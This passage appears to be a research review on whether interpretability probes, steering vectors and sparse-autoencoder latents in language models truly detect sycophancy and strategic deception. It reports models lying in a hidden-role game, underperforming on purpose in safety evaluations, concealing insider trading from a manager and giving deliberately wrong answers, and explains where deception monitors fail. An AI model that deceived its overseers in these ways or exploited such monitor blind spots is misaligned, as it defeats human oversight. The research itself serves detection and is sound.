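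If that is right, a more specific direction may exist. However, the two groups also differ in topic, since one is mostly about pets, drinks and seasons and the other is about science. Buchan recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, so repeated trials of one question should have produced nearly the same vector. The comparison is therefore largely between topics, whereas the random splits mixed them. Comparing two groups of taste questions would show how much of the difference comes from topic.

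Many of the direction's disagreement examples were statements that the model reliably rejects, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, so the direction may partly track how implausible the user's statement is.

### A capitulation direction that disappeared

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in to an objection. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then responded to the answers with one of four scripted objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert. When their first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively.

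In a pilot with 52 conversations, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a difference-in-means direction for Qwen that reached an AUROC of 0.81, but they tested it on the same conversations they used to compute it. Each activation vector had 1,536 entries, and with so many dimensions and so few examples, a difference in means can separate the examples under almost any labelling. When they held out whole questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

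They held out questions and not single conversations because each question appeared with up to four objections. Leaving out one conversation would have kept near copies of it in the training data. The results for the full sample were:

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the training conversations | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Tested on held-out questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Shuffled labels, average | 0.50 | 0.49 |
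| Shuffled labels, average plus two standard deviations | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Control direction, tested on held-out questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the shuffled-label control, they randomly reassigned the labels "gave way" and "held firm" among the conversations about each question, then computed a new direction and tested it on held-out questions as before. They repeated this twenty times to see what results the procedure gives when the labels are meaningless. Shuffling within each question keeps its number of "gave way" labels the same, so the control also accounts for some questions being easier to give way on.

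Qwen's direction barely beat this control, and Llama's did not. Qwen's score is also the best of 28 layers, which probably inflates it. Both scores were well below 0.70, the minimum that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance for a usable direction.

The control direction distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one. Its perfect score shows that the procedure can find a direction, but this one was easy to find because an objection makes the prompt longer and changes its format. The result also covers only two very small models and one position in the text, just before the second answer. A capitulation direction may exist in larger models or elsewhere in the network.

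Input synthesis can mislead, because a search on the pilot direction would still have found text that strongly activated it, even though the direction could not predict capitulation on new questions.

### Steering a few attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, also studied capitulation and had more success with somewhat larger models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their best probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate. Model size may explain part of the contrast with Aamir and Bin Adil. Another likely reason is that the labelled examples include the second reply, and sycophantic replies often open with phrases like "You are absolutely correct to question me!" A probe applied to activations after those words could succeed by detecting an apology.

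Genadi and colleagues then steered the models with the probes' directions in different parts of the network. Steering worked best in a small set of attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe directions in selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
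| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The Llama result is impressive even compared with random directions, but the Gemma result is much weaker. The published Gemma percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. If so, capitulations fell from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

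The published accuracies suggest that steering didn't work by making the models ignore all objections, including justified ones. They imply that Gemma corrected an initially wrong answer on about 12% of questions without steering and 18% with it, while Llama's figure went from about 12% to 11%. In one example, the steered Gemma still apologised for its first answer but then repeated it correctly, so steering evidently did more than suppress apologies.

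These results fit one of Buchan's explanations, that individual heads represent kinds of agreement separately but the residual stream mixes their signals. Steering the same heads while users make correct statements would test this directly.

### Reducing sycophancy with a different label

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy with persona vectors, which were not built for that purpose. Each vector is the model's average activation while playing a role minus its average activation as an ordinary assistant. The researchers compared these vectors with a direction built to target sycophancy, computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated view on a philosophical question.

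Vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge achieved on average 68% of the targeted sycophancy direction's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. These persona vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted direction, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. In Gemma, steering along them made the model less sycophantic even though the similarities were zero or slightly positive, meaning that any overlap was towards the sycophancy direction.

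Successful steering doesn't show which label a direction deserves, because a "skeptic" direction and a "sycophancy" direction can have similar effects on a sycophancy test. In Qwen, even random vectors of the same size reduced sycophancy on average, and the effects of the three persona vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. The role names were also poor predictors of the vectors' effects. Vectors for conformist roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering towards the Scientist role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, reducing it required steering away from that role.

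Kelkar and colleagues also tested Qwen on eight true and eight false factual claims. When steered with the targeted direction, the Skeptic vector or the Judge vector, the model gave the correct fact every time. This is encouraging after Buchan's result, but the sample is small. If steering had a 14% chance of making the model get each true claim wrong, the model would still get all eight right 30% of the time.

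### Truth and personality

Some sycophancy directions seem to track truth as well as agreement. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023) found that a direction built from opinion questions also changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* used individual SAE latents from such directions to score the possible answers to exam questions. Single latents were most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

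Genadi and colleagues found less overlap between sycophancy and truthfulness directions in attention heads, where their average cosine similarity was −0.22. Steering along the truthfulness directions made Gemma more accurate but did not stop it from giving in to the user.

Claimed sycophancy directions may also track personality. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B-it personas that agreed out of warmth, a desire for approval or a fear of conflict. Probes distinguished the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards, although a language model judging only the replies often confused them. This separation is not surprising, because the personas' instructions were in the prompt. Accuracy was still 96.7% without those instructions, but Jain and colleagues caution that the probes may be picking up regularities in the wording of the situations.

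The three kinds of activation also shared a dominant direction, which is probably what an ordinary sycophancy vector captures. Jain, Yost and Abdullah had earlier found that such a vector was most similar to one for extraversion (*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, 2025). People who rated chatbots with the Social Sycophancy Scale likewise associated sycophancy with extraversion, agreeableness and empathy.

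Some of these associations may come from how researchers collect the examples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a common method, which is to generate replies under one system prompt that encourages sycophancy and another that encourages ordinary helpfulness, then filter them with a judge. The resulting direction could track sycophancy, a lively tone, or playing a character who flatters people.

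### What would a synthesised text look like?

No published study appears to have searched for text that maximises a sycophancy direction. The closest is *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, which used EPO to find text pointing as far away from sycophancy as possible. The search scored eight-token texts appended to questions in which a user states an opinion.

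One of the texts for Llama 3.1 8B was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,", which has no obvious connection with candour. Texts from this search reduced the model's sycophantic answers from 72.5% to 49.9%, while the figure was 74.1% with texts from a search on a random direction, so the choice of direction mattered. But each question had two possible answers, so a model that could no longer process the question would also score about 50%.

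Some of the texts exploited the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)", and the search found texts containing the letter "b", which made the model more likely to choose the other answer. Another search produced a text that included "It is essential to correct misconceptions", but those words came from the sentence the search started with, so they don't confirm the direction's label.

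We can only infer what a search in the other direction would find. Suppose a researcher computes the difference in means between replies that agree and replies that disagree, and calls it a sycophancy direction. The text that maximises it could be something like "Yes, absolutely, you're so right, I completely agree". A reader expecting sycophancy would accept this as confirmation, although it is just emphatic agreement. Buchan's direction came from the ends of prompts, so a search on it might instead return a user's statement that is hard to disagree with.

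Two short conversations would distinguish an agreement direction from a sycophancy direction. The user says that the Earth is flat in one and round in the other, and the reply to both is "Yes, you're right." An agreement direction should score the two replies similarly, whereas a sycophancy direction should score the flat-Earth reply much higher.

A difference between these scores could also mean that the direction tracks false replies or false claims by the user. Two more conversations, in which the reply is "No, that's wrong", would separate those possibilities. These are the scores to expect from a direction that tracks only one thing:

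| User's claim and reply | Agreement | False reply | False claim by the user | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth, "Yes" | High | High | High | High |
| Round Earth, "Yes" | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Flat Earth, "No" | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Round Earth, "No" | Low | High | Low | Low |

If a search returned the first conversation, that conversation would fit all four labels equally well. The researcher would need questions on many topics, all with answers the model knows, and should vary the wording of the replies so that the result doesn't depend on the word "yes".

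The researcher could make a similar comparison with the search itself by fixing the user's statement, letting the program change only the reply, and running the search once with a true statement and once with a false one. If the direction tracks agreement in general, both searches should reach about the same score. If it tracks sycophantic agreement, no natural reply to the true statement should score as high as the best reply to the false one, and any reply that did would be worth checking as a possible exploit.

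## What do claimed deception directions turn out to track?

Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the user said and on what is true. Deception also depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve, which is harder to see. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to accomplish something. This definition excludes honest mistakes and falsehoods that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe.

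The sentence "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" is a lie if a student invents it to excuse late homework, but honest if the surgery took place or if an actor is rehearsing the line. If a search on a supposed deception direction returned this sentence, the reader would have to guess the speaker's intent.

Even a full conversation may not show whether a model is being strategically deceptive. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs to change what the opponent believes, and only this kind of deception is strategic. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be bluffing, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Seeing whether it keeps whining at a sceptical owner would help distinguish the two. Researchers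 would have to vary a model's situation in the same way, and a single transcript shows only one situation.

In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter and often added that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter alone looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit this. Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have wanted to deceive and failed to hold back the disclaimer.

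### Probes for strategic deception

Much of the evidence concerns two linear probes that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained the instructed-pairs probe on the unfinished facts that Bajwa and Poesio also used, in which the same true statement follows an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at each token of the statement except the last five. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain that without those last tokens, the probe has no information about whether the statement turns out true, so it has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

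The role-play probe came from short scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. In one of them, an athlete hides an ankle injury from a coach.

The instructed-pairs probe was trained on fragments of true statements but tested on quite different situations. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip against company policy and then has to report to its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests like these, but its developers acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception and not deception itself. The trading test is also ambiguous. Its prompt gives the bot a name and an elaborate persona, so the model may be playing a character who deceives.

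The same recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets. It reached 0.984 where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a set of questions about well-known facts, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, a prompt asked the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX, the model answered truthfully, but the probe wrongly flagged the answer as deceptive.

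### Honest texts that look deceptive

*Position* tested the two original probes on texts that resemble deception but lack the intent to deceive. Some were obviously false replies, such as a sarcastic claim that nobody has heard of the *Mona Lisa*, or a round of the game Wrong Answers Only. Others came from characters with limited knowledge, such as an alien or a medieval peasant. In the rest, the model took deceptive lines from the role-play scenes and recited them as an actor, paraphrased them or translated them into Spanish. The table shows how often each probe wrongly classified these texts as deceptive.

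| Honest texts | Instructed-pairs probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, Wrong Answers Only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% | Below 36% |

The recital result is the most damaging, because the model says the same words as the original liar and the honest setting barely lowers the probes' scores. A deceptive topic can't fully explain this, since the paraphrases and translations keep the lie's meaning and the probes mostly didn't flag them. The probes may instead respond to speaking in character, which an actor does and a translator doesn't. Alternatively, the paraphrases and translations may have scored lower because they included remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version", which diluted the average.

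The low rate for the alien may also have a simple cause. In the published example, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country on Earth.

*Position* concludes that these probes respond to role-play, to false information or to text related to deception, but doesn't extend this to other probes. Its figures also depend on the threshold. A higher threshold could separate real lies from sarcasm if the lies score higher, but false-positive rates alone can't show whether the lies score higher. The test was also slightly unfair to the instructed-pairs probe, which was trained on unfinished statements but tested on complete replies, including any falsehoods.

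These stress tests are a kind of input synthesis guided by a rival hypothesis instead of a gradient. A gradient-guided search optimises only for a higher score, and often returns a text that fits both the label and its rivals. Here the researchers picked a rival, such as role-play, and wrote texts that should score high if the rival is right and low if the label is right. That is why an honest recital was much stronger evidence than a synthesised lie in the earlier likelihood-ratio example. The texts are also ordinary prose, so their high scores are hard to dismiss as off-distribution exploits. However, like any newly written test, these tests cover only the rivals that somebody thought of.

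### Lying or disobeying?

Under one definition of lying, the role-play probe was right about the peasant. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition because a falsehood can harm the user who reads it, whatever the model's reason for writing it. By this definition, a peasant who says that the human eye can see evil spirits is lying, so the role-play probe's 96% is a success and the instructed-pairs probe's 4% is a failure. The same scores can therefore count for or against a probe, depending on whether its label is "deception" or "falsehood".

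Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They first placed each reply after the instruction that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's instruction. They then placed the true and false replies after the same character instruction.

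They also wrote three sets of texts in which truth conflicted with one other thing the direction might track. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the truth contradicted a character's private belief. In the third, the true answer broke an instruction. For example, one prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)", which is correct but uses the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction.

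An AUROC below 0.5 here means that a probe tends to rank false replies as more honest than true ones. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, including a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves:

| Test | Instructed-pairs probe | Role-play probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different instructions for true and false replies | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Same character instruction for both | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.976 |
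| Truth is the less likely answer | 0.399 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Truth contradicts the character's belief | 0.747 | 0.640 | 1.000 |
| Truth breaks an instruction | 0.170 | 0.393 | 1.000 |

The instructed-pairs probe ranked a false statement that followed instructions as more honest than a true one that violated them 83% of the time, much as the Gemma version had flagged the honest Boeing spokesperson. Its training data may explain this. A true statement follows an instruction to be honest but seems to violate an instruction to be deceptive, so the label "deceptive" is paired with disobedience. Cutting the last five tokens from the training statements only partly hides this.

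The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. But the probe learned to separate true statements from false ones, so it would presumably flag sarcasm too.

Passing every listed test doesn't guarantee that a detector tracks deception either. Another detector uses the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied. In Gemma 4 31B, this detector was nearly perfect on all three rival tests but scored only 0.171 when true and false replies shared a character instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

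### Reading a lie and telling one

A probe can also detect deception in a text without detecting an intent to deceive in the model that reads it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash. One test replayed work by another model, Gemini, through GLM, and the falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. GLM was only processing what Gemini had written, so the signal must have come from GLM's representation of the text.

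That can still be useful for monitoring, but the AUROC overstates how well the probe would work in practice. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results for newer probes, including on deception that the model never puts into words. Some of its tests use falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. In one, the researchers keep only exam questions that a model answers the same way all ten times, then add a hint that pushes it towards another answer. If the model switches, they treat the new answer as contrary to its belief. They then test the probe on a follow-up exchange, so that it cannot succeed just by recognising a deceptive topic.

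But the hint might change what the model believes, in which case the new answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues found something similar when they told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, which they took as a sign that the prompt had changed its belief about itself.

### How much does each kind of evidence support?

*Position* sorts claims about behaviours such as deception into three levels. Behavioural evidence shows that a model produces a certain output under stated conditions, such as false statements at some rate. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect, such as leaving people with false beliefs. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and obtaining it requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

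A study doesn't have to work through the levels in order. Behavioural evidence may be enough to justify monitoring a model, while a claim about its intentions needs causal evidence. As an example of causal evidence, *Position* cites a study that removed a single direction from several models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept their general abilities.

A synthesised text alone doesn't reach any of these levels, because it shows what a direction responds to, not what the model does. Prompting the model with the text can provide behavioural evidence, but a causal claim would also need the ablation tests described earlier.

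### One direction or several?

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of honest and deceptive instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgeries, and trained a probe on each pair. On the ten datasets, the best single probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure overstates the method's performance because they chose the probes after seeing the results.

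A fairer test used new scenarios for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The 16 probes also fell into four groups, and scores within each group tended to rise and fall together. One group contained evasion, exaggeration and forgery. Control probes for harmless behaviours, including role-play and joking, formed a fifth group, which counts against the idea that all the deception probes simply detect role-play.

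Natarajan and colleagues go further and conclude that the probes capture intent. In a study of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. But the two halves of a training pair differ only in their instruction, so the instruction would dominate the results whether the direction tracked intent, role-play or obedience.

A monitor would mostly need to detect deception that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that either instructed it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 expected by chance. A similarity of 0.52 means that about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

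Probes trained on spontaneous deception separated instructed examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. When probes were trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous examples, the best AUROC was 0.918. Probes trained to tell instructed fabrication, omission and honesty apart recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Researchers who train probes on instructed lies because they are easy to collect may therefore be using the less useful training data.

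The instructed directions worked better for steering. Steering against the instructed fabrication direction turned 97% of the spontaneous fabrications into honest responses, although there were few cases. Random directions did so 35% of the time, so a good part of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model.

The direction could be tracking a mismatch between prompt and reply rather than intent. Every scenario in both settings stated a fact that a deceptive reply then contradicted or left out, so a direction that tracks this mismatch would carry over between them just as well.

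In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined which parts of a deception probe generalise. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for the role-play scenes and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance, where an ordinary probe reached AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.606. They then split the activations into 100 principal components and used labelled test examples to pick the ones that helped most. Probes limited to about 15 components reached 0.929 and 0.832.

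The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenes, and they were not the ones that carried over. This is a problem for input synthesis, because a search on the whole probe would target these components and might return a text full of those surface features.

Reading examples did help at a finer scale. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the eight most and eight least activating scenes for each component and judge whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. A probe that used only the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading without any labelled examples from that test, but only 0.662 on underperformance. The components that helped most also differed between tests, and only five were chosen for more than one of the three test sets. A single "deception direction" may therefore be a mixture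 whose useful parts change with the situation.

### Latents labelled "deception"

The evidence on SAE latents seems contradictory. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave models the hidden role of faction leader in a game. The other players asked the model directly which side it was on, and it would probably lose if it told the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

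In Gemma 2, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the model's lies. Only a latent labelled as secrecy activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 related latents up or down, and the model still lied. For example, it kept outputting "I am a Snail" when its secret role was leader of the slugs. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked on topics.

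There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lie but left the text barely coherent. Boosting a latent labelled as linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions. Boosting "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie when it otherwise would not have. The labels were evidently a poor guide to how the latents would affect the model's output.

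Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got a different result in the same Llama model. One of their latents, "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", has the same label as one that DeLeeuw and colleagues tried. Berg and colleagues steered two to four deception and role-play latents at a time while the model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 when they suppressed the latents and 0.20 when they amplified them. Suppression gave the better score in 28 of 29 comparable categories. They suggest that the latents may belong to a general honesty axis.

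Both results can hold because the tasks are different. A model can repeat a common misconception without trying to mislead anyone, whereas in the game it lies to achieve a goal that the prompt tells it to pursue ruthlessly. Latents that affect how readily a model repeats misconceptions may have little effect on how it pursues that goal. A modest shift towards truth would also be clear across 817 questions but might never change a single answer that the model strongly favours. DeLeeuw and colleagues saw steering change the wording of a lie, but the model still lied.

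Both figures, 0.44 and 0.20, also come from steered models, so the gap between them doesn't show that suppression made the model more truthful than it is without steering. Amplification may just have made it less truthful. Steering with random latents would show how much of the gap comes from disturbing the model.

A latent could also be inactive during lies and still affect honesty when steered. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering can have effects that a latent's activating texts don't predict. Berg and colleagues' steering changed the activations even where a latent was inactive. It is unclear whether this happened here, because the inactive latents were in Gemma and both steering experiments were in Llama.

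*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selected units by their effects instead of using labels. It used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate one of the model's layers, and prompts in which the model knows a secret key. A unit counted as a deception feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the key, and 112 units qualified. But the test counts every reply that doesn't reveal the key as deceptive, including open refusals and gibberish, so some of the 112 may have more to do with confidentiality or confusion.

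### What would a search find?

No published study appears to have run a search such as EPO on a direction claimed to represent deception, although the method of Thompson and colleagues would work on one. Two experiments already described come close. De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated texts for a vector about deceiving users to help them. Graham and colleagues ran EPO on a probe for an audit trigger, but that probe detected the cue for underperforming, not an intent to deceive.

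Judging from the stress tests, a search on the role-play probe might return a character's excuse, and a search on the instructed-pairs probe might return a sarcastic falsehood or a truth that breaks an instruction. A reader expecting deception would probably accept the excuse as an example of deception.

A more useful search would keep the reply fixed and change only the text before it. If the reply is always "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", any change in the score at those words must come from the context. If the highest-scoring context is a student inventing an excuse, and rehearsals and true accounts score much lower, the direction responds to something close to deception. If a rehearsal scores just as high, "role-play" is a better label for the direction. A nonsensical context that scores higher than either would probably be an exploit.
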